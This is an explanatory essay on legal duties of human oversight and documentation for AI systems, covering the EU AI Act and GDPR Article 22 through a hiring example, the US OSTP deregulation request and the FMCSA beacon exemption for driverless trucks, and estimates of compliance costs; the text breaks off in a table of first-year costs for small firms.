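# Human oversight and documentation duties in AI regulation: what they cost and whom they protect

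## What do human oversight and documentation duties require, and of whom?

Human oversight duties legally require a person to supervise an AI system and to have the knowledge, authority and means to correct or stop it. Documentation duties require an organisation to write down how it built and tested a system, log what the system does, or record the reasons for a decision. Lawmakers have imposed both for AI used in hiring, lending, policing and border control, often in the same statute.

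Hiring shows how the duties work. Suppose a retail chain in Ireland receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys software that reads every application, then scores and ranks the applicants by likely job performance. A recruiter interviews people from the top 100, and the other 1,900 get a rejection email. One of them may have been a good candidate whom the software marked down for a gap in her employment history. She doesn't know that, and neither does the recruiter, who never opened her application.

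### Rules that assume a person, and rules written for AI

Some of the law that applies to such cases is much older than the software and was written when only people could do the work. It requires a licensed engineer to sign structural drawings, a driver to control the vehicle, and a caseworker who refuses a benefit to write down the reasons. The signature or written reasons tied a person to the result. Similarly, if the rejected applicant sues the retailer for discrimination, a court may expect the company to explain why it turned her down, which presumes that someone there knows.

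Newer rules start from the assumption that software will produce the score or decision, and they add requirements for human oversight and documentation. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is a detailed example. The EU amended it in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current version. The Act's duties for hiring software will apply from 2 December 2027.

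Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, already binds the retailer. It doesn't fit neatly into either family, because it covers automated decisions whether or not AI makes them, but protects people by providing a human decision-maker.

### Is the ranking software covered, and who answers for it?

The AI Act applies its strictest duties short of a ban to high-risk AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Recruitment is one of those uses, and the annex mentions software meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

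A vendor can avoid the high-risk label if its product poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts applications by date of arrival might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by expected performance looks like profiling. The GDPR's explanatory text (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) includes predicting someone's "performance at work" in its description of profiling.

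According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, similarly notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even where a human makes the final choice. A vendor that believes its product is exempt must document that assessment before selling it, and must also register the system.

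The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider, here the software vendor, develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the system in its own work.

If the retailer puts its own brand on the software or substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties. A company also becomes a provider if it gives a general-purpose AI system a new, high-risk purpose. On a plain reading of Article 25, an employer becomes a provider when its HR department sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

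### What the vendor must write, log and build

Article 11 requires the vendor to draw up technical documentation before selling the software and to keep it current. The documentation is for regulators and, for some products, notified bodies, which are outside organisations that assess compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the ranking software, the vendor would have to explain the algorithm's general logic, what it optimises for, and what its designers assumed about the people it assesses. The vendor must also document where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled that data. The file must state the software's accuracy for particular groups of people and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The tests must cover potentially discriminatory impacts. If the vendor trained the software on past hires who hardly ever had career breaks,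 a regulator should be able to learn that from the file. Smaller firms may provide this information on a simplified form.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, follow the product after its sale and monitor it in use. The Act lists what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

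Article 12 gives no such list for hiring software. It does not expressly require a log of each applicant's score or the factors behind it, so the vendor has to work out which events are relevant. Harmonised standards may settle this. These are European technical standards, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

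Unlike the technical file, which is for regulators, the instructions for use required by Article 13 are for the retailer. They must set out the software's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups. They must also help the retailer interpret the output. For example, a recruiter could not learn from a score alone that scores are less reliable for people returning to work after a long absence. If she reads this in the instructions, she has a reason to look again at a low-ranked application.

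Article 14 then requires the vendor to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor may build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the retailer to carry out, or do both. Osborne Clarke's text sets out five things that the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
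- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The vendor must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much open to dispute. A stop button, for example, matters more on an industrial robot than in ranking software. For the ranking software, the fourth ability matters most because a recruiter who cannot move a candidate up the list or bypass the list altogether has little oversight.

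The rule is again stricter for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, a requirement that does not apply to hiring. EU or national law can lift it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can do a great deal of damage. The drafters also tried to limit the burden. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and an automatic log entry for each verification could be enough.

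Article 18 requires the vendor to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires it to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the most likely to create such an exception, because it limits how long anyone may hold personal data.

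### What the retailer must do

Article 26 requires the retailer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to interview anyone outside the top 100 lacks the authority to override the ranking, even if the software allows it.

The retailer must also use the software according to the vendor's instructions and monitor how it runs. Where the retailer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and alert the vendor or distributor and the regulator. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, the same minimum as the vendor. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, which is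 the only duty in Article 26 whose result applicants see themselves.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to carry one out. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If a city council bought the same ranking software, it would have to describe, before first use:

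- how, how often and for how long it would use the system;
- which groups of people the system was likely to affect, and what harm they risked;
- how human oversight would work;
- what the council would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain.

The council would then notify the regulator of the results. It could refer to an existing data protection impact assessment where the two overlap. Applicants to the council and to the retailer would face the same software, but only the council's use of it would get this extra scrutiny.

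### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no human takes a meaningful part in it. An organisation may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

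The article is worded as a "right", but regulators apply it whether or not anyone invokes it. The Irish Data Protection Commission states in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that such processing "is permitted only" under one of the exceptions. The explanatory text in the Official Journal of the European Union gives e-recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. The 2016 wording still applies while the EU institutions negotiate a reform of the GDPR. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reported in October 2026 that Parliament had yet to reach a position.

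The 1,900 rejection emails are therefore a problem now, a year before the AI Act's duties begin, because nobody read those applications. The retailer might argue that automated sifting is necessary because no recruiter could read 2,000 applications before offering contracts. If a regulator accepts that argument, the retailer must offer human review to anyone who asks. If not, and neither consent nor a specific law permits the automated decisions, a person must take a meaningful part in every rejection.

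Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer understands the output, considers the case and can change the result. Data protection guidance from the research project PANELFIT likewise calls for a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who makes "a thorough assessment of all the relevant data".

### In the loop and on the loop

People often conflate Article 22 and Article 14, which both concern human involvement in automated systems. Article 22 restricts decisions made without a person, whereas Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene. A system can meet that requirement while producing thousands of results without anyone intervening.

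This difference is usually described as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn the distinction into a causal test of whether the process would still produce a result without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and so in the loop. If it would, the person is a "switch", who can prevent or change the result but isn't needed to produce it.

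A driver can be in the loop for some of a car's decisions and on the loop for others. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but on the loop for the route, which the car chooses by default and the driver can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person could still adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a further, anticipatory way of being on the loop.

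They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as a demand for a human in the loop. Oversight under Article 14 is, on their account, a form of being on the loop, and it takes more than the right position: the person must be prepared and able to intervene effectively. The causal test alone cannot show whether anyone is paying attention. A compulsory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so a recruiter who clicks "confirm" on 1,900 unread rejections is in the loop and protects nobody. Applied to the retailer, the two rules come apart like this:

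| What the recruiter does | Position | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each application with its score, then decides | In the loop | Normally does not apply, because a person decides | Can comply, if she has the training and authority to depart from the score |
| Confirms rejections in bulk, unread | In the loop, in form only | Probably still applies | Doubtful, even if the software allows an override |
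| Has 48 hours to stop each rejection before it goes out | On the loop | Applies to every applicant whose case nobody considers | Can comply, if she has the time and information to intervene |
| Checks a week's logs after the emails have gone | On the loop, after the fact | Applies | Helps with monitoring, but comes too late to stop a rejection |

Even the first arrangement carries some legal risk. In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux mention, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. That ruling concerned credit, but the same argument could apply to a ranking that recruiters routinely follow.

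### Why oversight and records need each other

The AI Act ties oversight duties to documentation duties because a reviewer needs information. The vendor's technical file must include an assessment of the human oversight the system needs. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. In remote biometric identification, the log names the people who verified a match, so someone can also check the overseers.

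An appeal needs a record too. If the applicant with the gap in her employment history contests her rejection, the reviewer needs her application as the software received it, her score, the version of the software that produced it, and some account of what that version rewarded and penalised. If she complains in the eighth month, the retailer may lawfully have deleted the logs. The vendor's ten-year file would still explain how the software worked in general, but the vendor's duty to keep it is owed to the authorities, and the file would not show what happened to her. The reviewer could read her application afresh, which might get her an interview but would not reveal whether the software had made the same mistake with other people.

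Records do little for a person who received a wrong score unless someone with the authority to overturn the result reads them. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, depends on both the records and a reviewer with that authority.

Critics say that these duties assume a human makes the decision, and so delay or block useful AI and burden companies with costs that outweigh the benefit. Defenders say that without them a wronged person cannot find an error, contest it or hold anyone responsible. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, therefore counts Article 22 among the GDPR's "key safeguards".

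## Where do rules written for human decision-makers get in the way of AI?

The White House has made a version of the critics' case. On 26 September 2025, its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, asking businesses and the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The administration had ordered this request in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

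OSTP argues that most federal regulation predates modern AI and so often assumes that people operate the system in question. It lists five assumptions of this kind:

- a person makes, documents and explains each decision, so that others can trace the reasoning to someone;
- legal responsibility falls on a person or on an identifiable decision point in an organisation;
- a person supervises the work, reviews it or can intervene;
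- organisations collect, keep and share data on a scale that predates AI training;
- regulators test and approve a finished product or a human service, not a system that goes on learning.

OSTP then sorts the resulting barriers into five kinds:

| Barrier | What it means | Remedy OSTP suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes a human, but AI could often meet the rule's goal if the agency applied it flexibly | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes, conditional or time-limited approvals |
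| Structural incompatibility | The law depends on a human actor, for instance because a statute requires a human decision-maker, and the agency has no room to adjust | New legislation or a comprehensive revision of the rules |
| Lack of clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but nobody is sure how | Guidance, standards, clearer enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that stops federal staff using it at work | None named |
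| Organisational factors | Staff lack skills or capacity, or an agency doesn't know it has the power to grant a waiver | None named |

Who can fix a rule that gets in the way of AI depends on whether the problem is a mismatch or a structural incompatibility. An agency can fix a mismatch by itself, perhaps for one company and for a few months, but Congress may have to resolve a structural incompatibility.

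OSTP also accepts that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's benefits, because people adopt technology they trust, and that trust depends on suitable rules. It says it is especially interested in rules that serve important purposes but contain requirements AI cannot meet. A rule about broken-down trucks is a good example.

### The driverless truck and the warning triangle

US federal rules for stopped trucks require someone to place warning devices on the road, which a truck with nobody in it can't do. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than normal traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers. Within ten minutes, the driver must also set out three reflective triangles or at least six fusees, a type of flare, at specified points behind and in front of the truck. If the truck is within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill, the positions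 change so that the surroundings don't hide the warning.

The self-driving vehicle developers Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, for an exemption so they could use flashing amber beacons mounted on the cab. The request covered trucks with Level 4 automation, which drive themselves within a defined set of roads and conditions. FMCSA invited comments in March 2023 and received 51, about evenly split.

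The triangle rule probably did not amount to a ban on driverless trucking, although *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls it "a de facto ban." The applicants told FMCSA that a truck with no human on board could not feasibly comply, but they also described the alternatives to an exemption as unnecessarily costly, which implies that there were some. After FMCSA denied the exemption, Aurora wrote in *Standing Up for Safety* that the decision did not prevent it from complying with existing rules at its driverless launch, then planned for April 2025.

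FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. By statute, it may grant an exemption only if doing so would probably be at least as safe as following the ordinary rule, and the applicant must supply the evidence. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the notice of refusal, reviews the two studies the companies submitted.

Waymo had sponsored a test of 48 drivers on a closed track in Virginia. In daylight, with the truck parked just after a curve, all 12 drivers tested with triangles detected and recognised it, as did 9 of the 12 tested with beacons. FMCSA said the beacons performed significantly worse in that condition. But with groups this small, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the two devices were equally good.

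Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total. Neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device, so neither could show whether drivers were responding to the beacon or the truck. In both studies, a person rather than the automated system apparently switched the beacons on.

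FMCSA also objected that the request was too broad. The companies wanted permission for every present and future operator of driverless trucks in the country to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency said they could still submit a narrower application with better-defined beacons.

Aurora sued, claiming the refusal was blocking progress in autonomous trucking. In October 2025, under a new administration, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and the company said it planned to drop the lawsuit, according to the trade site TruckDriversUS. FMCSA then kept extending the waiver. Its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) covers the last period, from 10 July to 9 October 2026.

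The waivers carried their own documentation duties. Under the terms in FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2026), companies had to report on how the beacons performed and to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. Aurora used the first waiver's results to apply for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), which opened the application to comment, summarises those results. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks travelled over 500,000 miles. Their beacons were on for nearly ten hours, without a malfunction or a collision that Aurora knew of.

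The ten hours matter more than the mileage, because the beacons do nothing while a truck is moving. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero crashes in ten hours rules out only a true rate above roughly one crash every three and a third hours of beacon use, which is far higher than anyone expected. The record shows that the equipment works, but it is very weak evidence on whether beacons prevent crashes as well as triangles do. Aurora expects to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and perhaps thousands within five years, so better data should follow.

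FMCSA granted the exemption anyway. It runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031, and other companies with equivalent trucks can use it if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. Cruz (2026) lists the main conditions in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The beacons must have a redundant power supply, meet set brightness levels and come on within five minutes. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and operators must file annual reports as well as crash reports.

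These conditions address FMCSA's earlier complaints about vaguely described equipment and poor monitoring. The complaint about curves is less clearly resolved. Aurora's application again relied on the two 2022 studies, and Cruz reports that the agency based its decision on Aurora's earlier studies and test data together with the new conditions.

### Does a beacon do the triangle's job?

The rule exists to warn approaching drivers early enough for them to slow down or change lanes. That purpose doesn't require a human, because a robot that placed three warning triangles correctly would fully serve it.

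But a driver can put the warning somewhere other than on the truck. Suppose a triangle stands 100 feet behind a 70-foot truck. A beacon on the cab is then about 170 feet further than the triangle is from a car approaching from behind, and the car covers that distance in just under two seconds at 65 miles per hour. On a straight road at night, a bright flashing light could easily make up for the difference. Around a blind curve, even the brightest light can't, but a driver can carry a triangle back to where people will see it. A tall trailer may also hide a light on the cab from cars behind.

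Warning triangles also work without electricity. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, made this point in FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. The owner of a three-truck fleet repeated it in a 2026 comment that CDLLife published, calling physical devices "a fail-safe". The new requirement for redundant power reduces the risk of a power failure, but it may not help much if the truck is on its side or on fire, two cases that a transport union raised in the first round of comments.

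Beacons can start flashing at once, while a driver has up to ten minutes to put out triangles, and the wind can't blow them over. They also spare drivers a dangerous walk beside traffic. FMCSA gave this last benefit little weight in 2024, because the companies wanted the exemption for trucks without drivers, but emphasised it when it approved the beacons in 2026. The benefit was somewhat more relevant by then, because Aurora's second application also covered automated trucks with a driver present.

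On the evidence so far, a beacon probably works about as well as triangles on a straight road, but this is unproven on sharp curves. The exemption is defensible as a supervised trial, but FMCSA had to find that it would be at least as safe as the ordinary rule, and the published studies provide little support for that finding.

### Is the person incidental to the rule, or part of it?

The truck case suggests testing other rules by asking whether anything would be missing if a machine performed the human's task perfectly. If not, the human requirement is incidental, and the remaining question is whether a particular machine is good enough. If something would be missing, such as a person who can answer for the decision or hear an objection, the human is part of what the rule provides.

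OSTP's categories sort rules by who has the legal power to change them, which is a separate question from whether a rule is a real safeguard or a historical accident. A statutory requirement that only Congress can amend can be a historical accident, while an agency may be able to waive a real safeguard with a letter.

Reading medical images is a disputed case. US federal standards for mammography require a qualified physician to interpret the images and the written report to name that physician. If the only purpose is to find cancers, it doesn't matter whether a physician reads the images, and regulators should judge software by how many cancers it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Defenders of the requirement would reply that a physician also considers the patient's history and earlier scans, and is answerable for a missed tumour. Software might learn to take the history and earlier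 scans into account. The need for someone to be answerable would remain however well the software performed, though a law could place that responsibility on a hospital or manufacturer instead.

Physicians may also help improve the software whose output they review. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in their submission to OSTP, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, describe software that looks for tumours in radiology images and improves with feedback from radiologists' reviews. They use this example to argue that the Food and Drug Administration should not treat every update as a new device. But if hospitals stopped having radiologists review the images, the software would lose a source of the corrections it learns from.

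The human is more clearly part of the rule for prescriptions. US law reserves certain drugs for prescription because they are not safe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. The signature also identifies someone whose licence a state board can suspend and whom a patient can sue. This looks like what OSTP calls a structural incompatibility, since the statute itself refers to a licensed practitioner.

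Even so, some signatures involve more judgment than others. When a doctor first prescribes a blood pressure drug, she has to choose it, set the dose and check it against the patient's other medicines. By the tenth renewal for a stable patient, the signature may be close to a formality, and Utah is piloting automated renewals. But a renewal may also be the only time anyone notices that the patient's kidneys are failing. The test therefore has to be applied to each use of a rule, because a requirement that is routine in one case can be a safeguard in another.

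### What the commenters asked for

OSTP received 793 comments before the deadline of 27 October 2025. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the large business lobby, sent one of the longer lists of requests. Much of it has little to do with human decision-makers: the Chamber also wants faster permits for data centres, clearer visa rules for AI specialists and a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The requests that do concern oversight and documentation include these:

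- remove requirements for manual controls from vehicles that drive themselves;
- let banks use AI to decide on some suspicious activity reports, which alert the authorities to possible money laundering;
- reduce the documentation that banking regulators expect for low-risk AI models;
- create a "safe harbor" for lenders whose models can't easily explain why they refused someone credit;
- make more use of waivers, which agencies rarely grant for AI.

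The test gives different results for different items. A brake pedal in a car that nobody drives is incidental. A suspicious activity report, however, can bring a customer to the attention of investigators, so there is a reasonable case for having a person review it first. The Chamber's account of the law is also unclear. Richards writes that regulations require humans to review and file the reports, but also that no rule clearly permits or prohibits full automation. If the second claim is right, the barrier is unclear law, and banks need guidance more than a waiver.

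Fruits and his co-authors at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation partly funded by companies with interests in these questions, argue more systematically that agencies should replace requirements about human procedures with performance standards. Federal aviation rules, for example, require a pilot to carry a certificate and pass a medical examination, which makes no sense for software. A performance standard for cars would test whether a car can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, with or without a steering wheel.

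They also show that a regulator's power to grant exemptions may not be enough, because a mismatched rule can still block a product for years. General Motors applied in January 2018 for permission to build a self-driving car that did not meet the standards written for human drivers. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its application in 2020, before any decision.

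Their argument is weaker on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Fruits and colleagues object that explanations do not directly advance the law's goal, which they take to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified groups. But explanations also help applicants correct mistakes. Someone who learns that a lender refused her because of an unpaid debt can point out that she paid it, and a performance standard for approval rates would not help her do that. The Act doesn't require a human to write the reasons, so this protection depends on the explanation rather than on human involvement.

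The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research group in Washington, calls on OSTP to withdraw the request altogether. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* describes existing laws as "a necessary protection" for the people whom AI affects. EPIC agrees that lawmakers wrote many of these laws without AI in mind, but concludes that people therefore need more protection, not less. It adds that removing rules would penalise companies that had already spent money complying with them.

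EPIC is right that OSTP's request was one-sided. OSTP asked people to identify barriers and ways around them, but not where the law protects people too little. However, EPIC doesn't go through individual rules, so its submission offers no way to distinguish requirements that protect people, such as explanations of credit decisions, from those that don't, such as brake pedals in driverless cars.

### What followed in 2026

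OSTP had said that it would not reply to individual submissions and that the request did not commit it to any action, so it is hard to trace later decisions to particular comments. The transport regulators, at least, moved in the direction that business groups wanted. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a strategy that includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). FMCSA's five-year exemption followed in October; the owner-operators' association objected to it, and autonomous trucking companies welcomed it (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

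Later that month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets vehicle standards, proposed to drop unnecessary manual controls. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a further change that would allow special lights to show other road users that a vehicle is driving itself.

The proposal on controls closely matches what the Chamber had requested, but the comments may not have caused it. In its letter, the Chamber credits the agency with already modernising its standards, and FMCSA granted Aurora's first waiver on 9 October 2025, more than two weeks before comments closed. The request on vehicle controls was also among the easier ones to grant, because a pedal serves no protective purpose if no one will press it. The Chamber's request on credit refusals is harder to grant, because a statute imposes the duty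 to give reasons and applicants still need those reasons when software makes the decision.

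## What does compliance cost, and does it hold back adoption?

The European Commission estimated the cost of oversight and documentation before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the best-known later estimates rework its numbers. All of these estimates are forecasts, and there is very little record of what companies spend to comply, because the Act's duties for uses such as hiring don't apply until December 2027.

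### What the Commission expected in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. If the system is high-risk, three further costs follow:

| Cost per system | What it pays for | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000–7,000, once | Data quality, documentation and information for users, beyond what firms would do anyway | Provider |
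| €5,000–8,000 a year | Human oversight | Deployer |
| €3,000–7,500, once | An outside body's review of the documentation, where the law requires one | Provider |

Human oversight accounts for the entire annual cost. The Commission expected it to take about a tenth of one employee's time. In the hiring example, the retailer, not the vendor, would pay for this.

The Commission also estimated a total cost for the EU of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, but according to a note in the assessment, this excludes human oversight. The Commission assumed up to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, with 5% to 15% of systems counting as high-risk. At €170,000 per system, that makes roughly 19,000 to 57,000 new high-risk systems. If each had one deployer paying €5,000 to €8,000 a year for oversight, this would add about €100 million to €460 million a year and roughly double the total. The added cost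 would be higher for popular software with many deployers, but some of them would supervise it even without a legal duty.

The figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team listed the tasks that each requirement would create. They took the time for each task from a standard German government table, multiplied it by an hourly wage of €32, and then added the cost of software and extra staff.

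The estimated cost of human oversight is €7,764, made up of 27 hours of staff time (€864), software (€500) and a tenth of a data scientist's year (€6,400). The estimate for record-keeping is €4,390, made up of 37 hours of work (€1,190) and a twentieth of a data officer's year (€3,200). The two longest record-keeping tasks are documenting how the finished system works, at nearly 15 hours, and protecting confidential information in the records, at 13 hours.

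Most of both figures is therefore salary, and the result depends on the guess that a system needs a tenth or a twentieth of one person's time. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether some systems would need a redesign. A tenth of a data scientist's time is about 195 hours a year, which may be enough to monitor a system but doesn't cover reviewing every case. Companies told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it because it was the EU average for the sector.

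Meeting all five requirements in the study (training data, record-keeping, information for users, oversight, and accuracy and robustness) costs €29,277 per system, or 17% of the development cost. Oversight and record-keeping account for €12,154 of that, about 7% of the development cost.

The Commission reduced €29,277 to its much lower figure in three steps. It removed €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, because a competent developer already tests whether a product works. It moved the €7,764 for oversight to the deployer. That left €10,780, from which it deducted about a third for other work that firms would do even without the law.

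Each step is defensible, but the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead, rejected the first draft, partly because the relative size of the costs was unclear. It approved the second in March 2021, but still found that the draft "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021). The published version does name the CEPS study as its source.

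### Thirty-one billion euros, or two?

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law, published a far larger estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. ITIF's summary of the report, *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), adds that the estimate excludes losses that are harder to measure, such as deterred investment in start-ups and entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

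CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study. It suggests that he multiplied the 17% overhead by all forecast AI investment. It objects that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for those, a firm would face the full 17% only if it did none of the required work already.

The yearly projections in the study bear this out. Adding them up for 2021 to 2025, on the higher of the study's two growth forecasts, gives these totals for the EU:

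| Assumption | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| The duties cover all AI, and no firm does any of the work already | €31.3 billion |
| The duties cover all AI, minus work firms already do | €24.2 billion |
| The duties cover the 10% that is high-risk, minus work firms already do | €2.4 billion |
| The same, plus an outside examination of every high-risk system | €4.4 billion |

The first total matches Mueller's, but it is the cost of a law that nobody proposed. Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Even if 35% of AI systems fell under the duties and no firm already did any of the required work, the total would be about €11 billion. Mueller argued that the Act would label a similar share of the non-financial economy, more than a third, high-risk. But CEPS points out that the Act regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it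 covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not timetabling software.

CEPS is right about the €31 billion, but its own total also rests on assumptions. Its researchers chose 10% before lawmakers had settled the list of high-risk uses, and wrote that the true share was unknown. To deduct existing work, they assumed that IT companies would already do half of what the law required, and that other sectors would do less, in proportion to how much data they use, but would gradually catch up.

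In *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), a WIRED article, Mueller accepts that the debate depends on how much AI counts as high-risk. He also says that his figure includes the cost of a quality management system, which the Commission left out. The €31 billion seems unlikely to include that cost, since the study's five requirements already account for the full amount. His separate estimate for a small firm, up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, clearly includes it.

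### Why fixed costs weigh on small firms

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. According to the WIRED article, Commission staff said that including the cost of this system would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

For a company without a quality management system, setting one up is by far the largest compliance cost. Renda and colleagues estimate that a firm with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system and take one AI product through assessment. Maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one full-time employee. A firm upgrading an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start.

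Less than half of the initial cost of €193,000 to €330,000 is for the quality management system itself. The rest pays for outside audits, an information security system, staff training and the product's own documentation. The numbers come mainly from two interviews with one specialist in health software at Philips, although six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic available. Medical devices usually need outside auditors, but the Commission's 2021 proposal let providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance. Without the auditors' fees, the initial cost drops to about €125,000 to €225,000.

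The burden per employee rises steeply as firms get smaller. The researchers treated half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the other half grow with the number of staff. They treated the annual audit and the full-time employee as entirely fixed. Their formula gives these first-year costs for a firm with no existing system and one product:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
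|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

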